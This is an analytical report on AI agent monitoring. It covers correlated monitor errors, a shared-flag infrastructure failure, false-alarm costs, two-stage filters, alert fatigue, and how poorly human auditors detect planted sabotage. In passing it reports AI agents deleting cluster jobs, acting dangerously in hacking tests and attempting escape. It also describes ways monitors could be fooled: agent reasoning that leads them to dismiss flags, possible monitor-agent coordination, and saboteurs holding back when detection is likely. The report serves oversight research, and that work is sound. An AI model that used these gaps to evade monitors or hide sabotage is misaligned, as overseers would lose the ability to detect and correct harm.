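How often monitors miss the same harmful action largely determines whether a developer should spend its money on auditors or on more software. Monitors could miss the same action for three reasons. They may have similar blind spots, because they learned from similar data or because some harmful actions are hard for any reader to recognise. They may rely on shared infrastructure, such as a single log or setting, so that one fault disables several of them. Or they may deliberately coordinate, with each other or with the agent. Evidence for one cause doesn't support the others, and researchers have far more evidence of similar blind spots than of coordination.

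### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment is still the best-known test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for an imaginary anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment.

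Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed in the million tests, and the average program failed about 700 times. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed. Some students had made equivalent mistakes in handling the same awkward geometry, which fits the theory that some cases are hard for everyone.

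Programs that students wrote for one invented problem can't show how often AI monitors fail together, so a developer that runs monitors from three companies still has to measure it.

### The same wrong answers

Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, mostly with exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong. They left out the other questions because two good models agree on most questions by both being right.

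On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair of models picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 13% of the time. On Helm, where each question has four options, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Nearly every pair matched more often than chance. But this is a weak test, because exam writers pick wrong answers that look plausible. People who took the same exams would probably match more often than chance too.

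Kim and colleagues then estimated which features made two models' errors more alike. On the Hugging Face questions, having the same developer raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points, and the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, having the same developer raised it by only 2.2 points.

Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm. By Kim and colleagues' estimates, two models of average accuracy from different developers gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was about 74%. On the Hugging Face questions, the same increase in accuracy raised the rate from 40% to 45%. Buying monitors from different companies should therefore help a little, but a developer would naturally buy each company's best model, and the best models make the most similar errors.

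The researchers also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 CVs fit each of 30 job descriptions, a task closer to a monitor's work than an exam is. The researchers hand-labelled 450 of the 1,800 pairings and measured how far each model's ratings were from the labels. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Having the same developer made no clear difference. Some of the correlation may come from the labels, since an odd label makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

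The match rate has a more basic limitation for monitoring. A monitor's verdict is usually yes or no, so two monitors that both miss a harmful action always give the same wrong answer. The important number is how often both are wrong, which Kim and colleagues' measure excludes by design.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that carries over better. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

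similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, on a scale where models with independent errors score 0 and identical models score 1. For questions with more options, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

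Goel and colleagues used this measure to test whether AI judges favour models like themselves. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate.

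Kim and colleagues found that their judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that shares a model's mistake marks the mistake as correct. A monitor could approve an agent's faulty action for the same reason, even if it is not lenient.

Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of popular frontier models became more similar as the models became more capable. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result on accuracy, though both groups relied heavily on multiple-choice questions and on models that are now well behind the best ones.

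### How many independent models a panel is worth

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured shared errors in forecasting by giving GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the model's probability of yes minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, but the mean was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions where he suspected this.

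A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent models. Suppose that the errors of *n* models all have the same variance, σ², and that the average correlation between pairs is ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the errors were independent, it would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. For Spiro's three, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. (Spiro himself puts it at about 1.3.) At that correlation, no number of extra models could raise the figure above 1/0.77, which is about 1.3.

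The formula assumes that the developer averages the models' outputs with equal weights and that the models' errors vary by the same amount. If the amounts differ, the formula describes an average of standardised errors rather than raw ones, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the models share, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their averages. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of a yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their outputs would not remove this bias.

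The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how much the models' blind spots overlap. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be perfectly correlated because they miss by the same amount however it lands. Some of the correlation between the three models must come from unpredictable outcomes like this. Human forecasters on Metaculus had a combined mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model, so unpredictability can explain only about half of the models' squared error. The rest could reflect shared mistakes, or news that the crowd had seen and the models had not.

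Spiro adds that human forecasters' errors usually correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people who answered these 568 questions. The models are also old; GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both came out in 2024.

Newer studies of AI judges have found less correlation, but still a lot. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another. The panel was equivalent to about two independent judges, and it did not meaningfully outperform its best member on any dataset. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for online shopping data, and this panel did outperform every individual judge. *RoPoLL* (2026) examined 13 judges that rated the quality of AI models' answers. The table applies the formula to each panel.

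| Study | Judges | Mean correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | roughly 0.4, implied by the result | 2 |
| *RoPoLL* | 13 | 0.49 to 0.71, depending on the dataset | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The correlations are not strictly comparable, because the studies use different tasks and define errors differently. But in all of them, going from three judges to 21 adds little.

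### From wrong labels to missed harm

Effective numbers describe averages, while a developer usually wants to know whether at least one monitor will flag a harmful action. If two monitors each miss a share *p* of harmful actions, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

*SynthAVE* reports separate correlations for judges from the same model family and from different families. The next table applies those correlations to two hypothetical monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions.

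| Correlation between misses | Comparable case | Both monitors miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent monitors | 1.0% |
| 0.34 | *SynthAVE* judges from different families | 4.1% |
| 0.53 | *SynthAVE* judges from the same family | 5.8% |
| 1 | Identical monitors | 10.0% |

Replacing one of two related monitors with a model from another family would reduce their shared misses by almost a third, but the pair would still share about four times as many misses as independent monitors would. In the earlier common-cause calculation, an independent person who read everything became more useful than a third monitor once the correlation between the monitors' misses reached about 0.06. If monitors behave at all like these judges, their correlation is well above that.

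Automated monitors may not miss the same harmful actions, even if their errors are correlated overall. A judge that mislabels a pair of shoes could be wrong in either direction, but calculating how often monitors fail together requires the correlation between misses alone. When harmful actions are rare, nearly all of a monitor's errors are false alarms, so a correlation calculated over all actions would mostly show whether monitors raise the same false alarms. Researchers therefore have to calculate the correlation separately for harmful actions.

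Little published work does this for monitors. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found that more skilled monitors agreed more about harmful items, and that mixing monitors from different model families did not improve detection. The agreement isn't necessarily bad, since two good monitors will agree whenever both recognise the harm. The result on mixing families is more discouraging for a developer that hopes to get an independent check by using a competitor's model. However, Jha tested only fairly small models, and not on long agent sessions.

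*SynthAVE* seems to point the other way, because it found that a judge from a new model family helped more than a new prompt for an old judge. But a new prompt for the same model is a very weak form of diversity, whereas Jha compared monitors of similar skill. A reasonable reading of both is that a developer should choose monitors for their skill first, and prefer a different family when two candidates are about equally good.

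### One setting that disabled two protections

Checks that are otherwise unrelated can fail together if they share infrastructure. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, these classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

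The cause was a flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off the classifiers' blocking. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) explains that it also switched off the logging of their alerts. Staff therefore had no record showing that the blocking was off.

A single flag disabled both blocking and logging for eleven months, although they look like two layers of defence. If each were out of action 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would be out together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. More accurate classifiers would not have helped, nor would a larger team of people waiting for alerts, because no alerts could reach them.

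The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could review them. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is fairly reassuring, but it relies on Sonnet 5 not having missed anything dangerous in the millions of exchanges it didn't flag.

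A fault like this is easier to find than a blind spot, provided someone looks for it. It affected all traffic on those platforms, so one test message that should have raised an alert would have exposed it. A random audit could also have exposed it if the auditors had sampled the raw transcripts and checked whether the classifiers had run. Auditors who sampled only the log of alerts could not have found it. Either check would also have required someone to think of the contractor platforms, which Anthropic's February Risk Report did not consider as a source of risk. The company now thinks it more likely that it has other such faults it doesn't know about.

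These classifiers guard against people who misuse a model, so the case isn't an example of agent monitors failing together. But agent monitors share infrastructure too. According to passages thezvi quotes from the August report, flags from Anthropic's two offline monitors go through a second stage of filtering that uses an automated summarisation tool. A fault in that tool could hide what both monitors had caught. Anthropic also plans to "gather, centralize, and maintain logs for all critical AI development activities". That should close some gaps in coverage, but if every monitor reads from one central log, a fault in the log could cause them all to miss the same activity.

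*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that the monitors that wrongly approved the same action were those that relied on the same source of information. A developer could reduce the risk of shared errors by giving one monitor the agent's transcript and another the network logs, even if both run on the same model.

### Why shared mistakes are not a sign of coordination

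Researchers have shown that some AI models will deliberately cover for other models in constructed tests, but this is not evidence that monitors do so in everyday use. Correlated errors on benchmarks are not evidence of deliberate coordination either, because the models in those studies answered without seeing each other's answers and had nothing to gain by matching them. Similar training data and hard questions are enough to explain the shared mistakes.

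The most extreme pair in Kim and colleagues' data shows that a correlation can be misleading. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22% of the Helm questions wrong, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, but an undisclosed connection is a much more likely explanation than collusion.

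Low correlations wouldn't rule out coordination either. Monitors coordinating with an agent would have reason to do well on benchmarks and routine tests, and to miss only the harmful actions that mattered to the agent. Their errors could look independent for years and then coincide completely. The effective-number formula can't put a limit on this risk because it assumes that the correlation on past cases will hold for future ones.

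A better sign of coordination would be a monitor whose verdict changed with details that should be irrelevant. For example, it might flag the deletion of a backup by a person but not by an AI agent. A blind spot about backups wouldn't explain the difference, because it should make the monitor miss both deletions. Even then, the monitor might be lenient towards AI agents without coordinating with them.

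### What would settle the question

A developer could measure the overlap with synthetic attacks, the invented transcripts that OpenAI and Anthropic already use to test their monitors. It would run every monitor on the same attacks, at the thresholds it uses in practice, and record which monitors missed each one. Separate detection rates don't show the overlap, because if two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, the share that both miss could be anything from zero to 10%. GovAI's proposed reporting standards would show how many attacks get through the whole pipeline, but not whether the monitors had missed the same ones.

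The test would need a lot of attacks. Out of 100, two independent monitors that each miss 10% would both miss about one, while the pair in the earlier common-cause example would both miss two or three. The developer could easily mistake one case for the other. Out of 1,000, the independent pair would both miss about 10 and the common-cause pair about 26. A result of 26 would put the true rate of attacks that both miss between about 1.7% and 3.8%, clearly above the 1% expected if the monitors were independent.

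The attacks should also vary in difficulty. If 900 of the 1,000 are crude, two monitors may have a very low rate of shared misses only because both catch all the crude ones. The developer would learn more from separate results for each kind of attack, including kinds that nobody used to tune the monitors.

The same attacks can help separate the causes. The developer could first give the transcripts to the monitors as files, then send them through the live system. If the monitors flag an attack in the file but raise no alert in live use, the fault is probably in the infrastructure. To test for coordination, the developer could change which model appears to have taken the action, or whether a report would lead to a shutdown, and see whether several monitors become lenient at once. Monitors that recognised the test could behave well during it, so a clean result would be much weaker evidence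 against coordination than against blind spots.

Synthetic attacks cover only the kinds of harm that someone thought to write down. Harmful actions from real use would be better evidence, but random audits find too few of them to measure the overlap. In the earlier example, 40 random audits a week found about one harmful action a year, so collecting a sample as large as the synthetic one would take about a thousand years. Auditors could still base a new set of synthetic attacks on each harmful action they find.

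## What false alarms cost

A developer worried about what its monitors miss could lower the score at which they flag an action. The monitors would then flag more of the harmful actions, including some that look almost ordinary. They would also flag many more harmless ones, and people or software would have to deal with each one.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that exactly one of the 100,000 actions in the running example is harmful this week. The developer sets a threshold at which the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 0.5% of harmless ones. That sounds like a good monitor, but 0.5% of 99,999 harmless actions is about 500 false alarms, against an average of 0.9 genuine ones. The chance that any particular alarm is genuine is

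0.9 / (0.9 + 500) = 0.18%,

or about 1 in 560.

This problem is well known in intrusion detection, where software watches computer systems for attacks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software. His example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the people who have the disease.

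In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

chance that an alarm is genuine = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

When *b* is tiny, *f* matters much more than *d*. If the monitor flagged every harmful action instead of 90% of them, the chance would rise only from 0.18% to 0.20%. Halving the false-alarm rate would almost double it. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the monitor could flag no more than about one harmless action in 110,000. The same monitor looks much better if harm is common:

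| Harmful actions among 100,000 | False alarms | Genuine alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.9 | 0.18% |
| 10 | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 495 | 900 | 65% |

An alarm with a 0.18% chance of being genuine is still informative, since a random action has only a 0.001% chance of being harmful. But the developer has 500 alarms and can audit only 200 actions a week. The next table compares the developer's options, assuming that auditors recognise half of the harmful actions they see and can deal with a typical alarm in 20 minutes, not the hour that a full audit takes.

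| What the auditors review | Chance of catching the harmful action | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of the 500 alarms, at random | 18% | 67 hours |
| The 200 highest scores | 35% | 67 hours |
| All 500 alarms | 45% | 167 hours |

Auditing everything takes two and a half times as long as auditing the top 200, and requires more than four people working full-time. The extra 300 audits take 100 hours and raise the share of harmful actions caught by ten percentage points. That is 1,000 hours for each additional harmful action caught, compared with about 190 hours for each one caught in the top 200.

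### How many alarms current monitors raise

The invented 0.5% is close to what developers report. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April alongside the model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of internal traffic that each of its offline monitors flagged. The monitor that reads only the agent's output flagged 1.2%. The one that also reads the prompt flagged 0.3% at first, and 1% after Anthropic let it reason before giving a verdict. These rates include a few genuine flags, but if misconduct is rare, they should be nearly the same as the false-alarm rates. Across 100,000 actions, they would produce 300 to 1,200 flags. Pistillo and colleagues' figures for August imply a lower rate, one or two transcripts per thousand.

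A monitor that raises more flags does not always catch more harm. With reasoning, the second monitor caught 93% of 69 runs in which an agent had completed a hidden harmful task, up from 70%. On a smaller set of difficult cases, its catch rate fell from 90% to 87%, and it flagged five of seven real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour, down from six. Those two drops are too small to mean much. The two flag rates also come from different stages of the model's internal use, so some of the rise in flags could reflect what the agents were doing. Still, a developer that triples its alarms would want to know which kinds of harm it now catches that it missed before.

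Anthropic has measured the false-alarm rate of a different kind of monitor, which checks actions before they run. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve risky commands by default. In "auto mode", an AI classifier approves or blocks them instead, and in August 2026 Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions.

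### Delayed work and unjust suspicion

False alarms can interrupt work as well as take up auditors' time. When a monitor pages OpenAI's staff about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which makes sense if a real breach could be disastrous. But it also means a harmless action can halt a training run just because it is hard to explain.

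A false alarm does much less harm if it blocks only a single action. When the classifier in auto mode blocks a command, it returns a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic had good reason to design it this way, because even a low false-alarm rate adds up. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 500 actions has a 1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ = 87% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent, so a system that ended the session at the first block would cut short most long tasks.

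For the same reason, the number of blocks is weak evidence of how useful a monitor is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with around 26 actions would include a block even if no agent had tried anything dangerous.

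Some alarms also cast suspicion on people. An auditor often has to ask whether an employee authorised the action, and in a company of 1,000 people, 500 false alarms a week would mean an average of one per employee every two weeks. Security testers would get more than most because their work involves making agents do suspicious things. Deliberate tests by staff caused many of the alerts in OpenAI's first five months of monitoring. People who have to keep explaining themselves might resent the monitor or move their work to tools it doesn't cover. Much would depend on how the auditors ask, and on whether repeated alarms count against someone even when all of them were false.

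### When people stop paying attention

The UT Austin lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* warn that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a detection system. Both have happened at Anthropic in some form.

Anthropic leaves its cyber classifiers off during hacking tests for this reason, and it leaves auto mode off too. It later found that auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it had studied in depth. A higher threshold would not have solved the problem of false alarms, since nearly everything an agent does in a hacking test looks like hacking. The cyber classifiers reacted to the instructions for the exercise before the agent had done anything. Anthropic has since built a monitor that looks for attempts to escape the test environment, which are a much better target because an agent has no legitimate reason to escape.

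Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, as false positives. This left flawed environments in training for longer than they should have been. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Real faults were common, so their rarity probably doesn't explain the dismissals. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix and reinstated them only after fixing them. But the company was also creating environments faster than it could vet them, and a reviewer with a long queue has an obvious reason to prefer calling a flag a false positive, since that closes the case.

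Hospitals and security centres call it *alert fatigue* when staff see so many alarms that they stop taking them seriously. With AI agents, the best evidence comes from permission prompts. A writer who tested Claude Code for Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* often didn't understand what the agent wanted to do or why. The writer got annoyed at approving command after command and began to give the agent blanket permission for many common ones. This seems to be normal. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off.

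Users who still see the prompts approve 97% of them. Careful users would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That comparison is also weak evidence, because people can reject a plan when they would simply prefer a different one.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is much stronger evidence. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless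 of session length.

These numbers call for some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who had clicked through quickly all along. The post also gives no false-alarm rate for the version of auto mode in the study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the gap is so large that these objections probably don't change the result that people who approve commands all day, while trying to do something else, miss most of the dangerous ones.

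An auditor's whole task is to look for harm, and nobody is waiting for the auditor to click, so 13.6% is not an estimate of auditor sensitivity. But a smaller effect of the same kind would matter a lot. Auditing all 500 alarms catches the harmful action 45% of the time only if auditors remain as sensitive as they were with 200. If the longer queue reduced their sensitivity from 50% to below 39%, they would catch the harmful action less often than if they had audited only the 200 highest-scoring alarms, despite spending an extra 100 hours.

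### Adding a second filter

To handle false alarms, most developers put a second automated filter between the monitor and the people who review its flags. Because a flag from the first stage then no longer blocks anything or reaches a person directly, the developer can tune that stage to flag more readily. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a two-stage system for screening conversations with users.

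Auto mode also has two stages, and Anthropic has published error rates for both. The first stage gives an immediate yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. The second reasons step by step about whatever the first flags.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
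| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some harmful actions that the first stage caught. These account for about six in ten of the misses in the middle row. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could be from about 8% to 30%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how many flags people can review. If the developer in the running example used a monitor with these error rates on its 100,000 actions, the first stage would flag about 8,500. Because that stage answers only yes or no, the auditors would have to pick their 200 at random, and their chance of catching a single harmful action would be about 1% (0.934 × 200/8,500 × 0.5). With the second stage, there would be only about 400 flags, and the chance would rise to 21%. If the auditors could review every flag, they would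 do better without the second stage, with a 47% chance instead of 42%. The second stage discards some true cases, but a developer with few auditors would have missed nearly all of them anyway.

The calculation assumes that the second stage makes mistakes at the same rate on every kind of harm, which is unlikely. Both stages of auto mode run on the same model and read the same text, apart from the final instruction, so neither can use information that the text leaves out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR", and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify an action in this way.

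An agent's own text may also lead a monitor to dismiss a real problem. In the most serious of Anthropic's hacking incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. The company's offline monitor, tested together with its second-stage filter, flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and left in the user's messages, the commands and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. Auto mode leaves out the agent's own text for this reason. A developer could make the two stages less alike by letting only one of them read the agent's reasoning. But if the first stage flags an action based on the commands, and the second clears it based on the agent's explanation, the action never reaches a person. Giving the second stage the agent's reasoning would help only if that stage could not use it to dismiss a flag on its own.

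The filters in Anthropic's internal monitoring discard 95% of what the fuller monitor flags. To test them, staff planted five harmful transcripts in a day's traffic, and the filters kept four. Five cases are far too few to be reassuring, since the true share of harmful transcripts kept could be as low as 28%. Estimating a rate near 80% to within five percentage points would take about 250 cases. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without checking how many harmful cases the new version discards.

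Real incidents have been lost there too. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers, probably because the second stage concentrates on the risks that Anthropic considers most serious. That priority is defensible when people can review only about 50 trajectories a week, but it means that the auditors would have seen nothing wrong in a week when an agent had done real damage and a monitor had flagged it.

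### Where to set the threshold

In principle, the right threshold follows from a simple comparison. An action is worth auditing if

p × s × H > C,

where *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, *s* is auditor sensitivity, *H* is the harm that catching it would prevent and *C* is the cost of the audit. In the running example, the 300 alarms below the top 200 contain the harmful action 20% of the time (90% minus 70%), so each has about a 0.07% chance of being harmful. With 20-minute audits and 50% sensitivity, reviewing them pays only if catching the action would save more than 1,000 hours of expert time. The loss of important backups could easily cost that much. A botched message to a colleague would not.

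Some of these numbers are easy to get. A developer can work out the cost of an audit from its own records, including the cost of any work that stopped during the investigation. It can run synthetic attacks to measure how many harmful actions its monitor flags, but it should record the results at several thresholds, not only the one it currently uses. It should also record the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic at each threshold, and both figures should cover the whole pipeline, including filters. The developer could plant test cases in both busy and quiet weeks to see whether auditors perform worse as the queue grows.

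The base rate is much harder to estimate. If agents take one harmful action every ten weeks instead of one a week, *p* is ten times lower, and the last 300 audits are worthwhile only if catching the action saves 10,000 hours. Random audits can set only a high upper bound on the base rate. As calculated earlier, 2,000 clean audits would be consistent with up to 300 harmful actions a week. At that rate, the same 300 audits would be worthwhile even if catching each harmful action saved only a few hours.

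With that much uncertainty, a single alarm threshold for all actions is hard to justify. The developer usually has a better idea of how bad an action could be than of how likely it is to be harmful. It could set a low threshold for the few kinds of action that might do enormous damage, such as changes to the monitors themselves, and accept that almost all of those alarms will be false. For actions it can easily undo, it could set the threshold high enough that auditors rarely see an alarm.

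## How often auditors miss subtle harm

A lower threshold sends more harmful actions to auditors, who must then recognise them. The running example assumes they recognise half, but that number is invented. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* describes a 2025 comparison in which people spent an average of 103 minutes on each transcript and reached an AUC of 0.65 at spotting hidden sabotage, compared with 0.87 for the best AI monitor.

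*AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that an auditor rates a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ten harmful and ten harmless transcripts, for example, would make 100 pairs of one harmful and one harmless transcript. With no ties, an AUC of 0.65 would mean that the auditor rated the harmful transcript higher in 65 of those pairs.

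AUC measures how well auditors rank cases, but auditors must also decide how suspicious a case has to be before they call it harmful. That decision affects both their sensitivity and their *specificity*, the share of harmless cases they clear. Auditors who called everything harmful would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so a sensitivity figure means little without the specificity. The running example has so far left out specificity, as if auditors never mistook a harmless action for a harmful one.

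### Ninety minutes with a research record

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement so far. A human researcher, standing in for a future AI agent, carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then repeated nine of them, some twice, while trying to reach a wrong conclusion without getting caught. This produced 22 records, and 25 auditors did 104 audits of them. Auditors had up to 90 minutes per audit to study the final report, the code and the logs. They also received two audits written by an AI model, and could use AI assistants and run their own experiments.

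Each auditor gave a probability that the record contained sabotage. The auditors' AUC was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.77), so they may have done no better than guessing. The table shows the results for three probability cut-offs.

| Probability at which a record counts as flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 27% |
| 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 54% | 51% | 69% |

The 55% in the middle row is close to the 50% assumed in the running example, but the auditors also flagged 17 of the 49 honest records they reviewed. If the developer's experts flagged harmless actions at the same rate in their 200 weekly audits, they would call about 70 harmless actions harmful every week and catch a harmful one every two or three weeks. Someone would then have to investigate all 70 or ignore most of them.

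Stricter auditors would make fewer false accusations, but they would also catch far fewer harmful actions. Suppose auditors have an AUC of 0.59 and their ratings of harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of the same width. If they wrongly flagged only 2.5% of harmless actions, or five a week, they would recognise about 5% of harmful ones. Targeted audits would then catch a harmful action 3.5% of the time, rather than 35%.

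Auditors also found it hard to work out what was wrong with a record. The researcher had planted 33 flaws, and because several people audited each record, the auditors had 155 chances to identify one. They fully identified a flaw 27 times (17%), partly identified one 14 times and missed it 114 times. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor identified even part of the problem. This is a serious limitation because a developer that knows only that a record looks suspicious can't easily repair the work or search for similar cases.

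Across the twelve sabotaged records, auditors' average suspicion had almost no correlation (0.10) with the damage done, measured by how far the report's conclusions had moved from the honest version. Before seeing any audit results, the researcher rated how easy each record would be to catch. No auditor identified any of the flaws in the three records rated hardest to catch, though two of those records were nearly identical. An agent that could predict detection this well, and held back when it was likely to be caught, would run a smaller risk than the average detection rate implies.

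The best AI auditors probably did better than people. Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the planted flaws, although it could not run experiments. The difference in AUC between it and the human auditors could be due to chance.

These results may be too pessimistic for audits of single actions. An expert reviewing a disabled security alert has one command to judge, while Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors projects that had taken days or weeks. Those auditors also had to tell sabotage from the honest mistakes that occur in any research. On the other hand, they knew to expect sabotage in about half of the records, which no real auditor could assume. One person who already knew the honest results created all of the sabotage, so a different saboteur might be easier or harder to catch.

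### Security flaws in short pieces of code

Code review is closer to an audit of a single action, because the reviewer judges a short piece of work. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of code. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The code had two versions, each with a different flaw caused by not checking user input properly.

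Eighty participants reviewed a version of the code with an SQL injection vulnerability, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker tamper with a database query, and 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 reviewed a version that accepted impossible quantities, such as negative numbers, and only 14 (21%) found the flaw. Both flaws were simple and visible in the code, so participants probably found the SQL injection more often because it was more familiar.

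Braz and colleagues had not told participants that the experiment was about security. After the first review, they told them the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and let them look again. Another 13 participants found the SQL injection and another seven found the less familiar flaw, raising the totals to 81% and 32%. The remaining 60 never found the flaw in their version.

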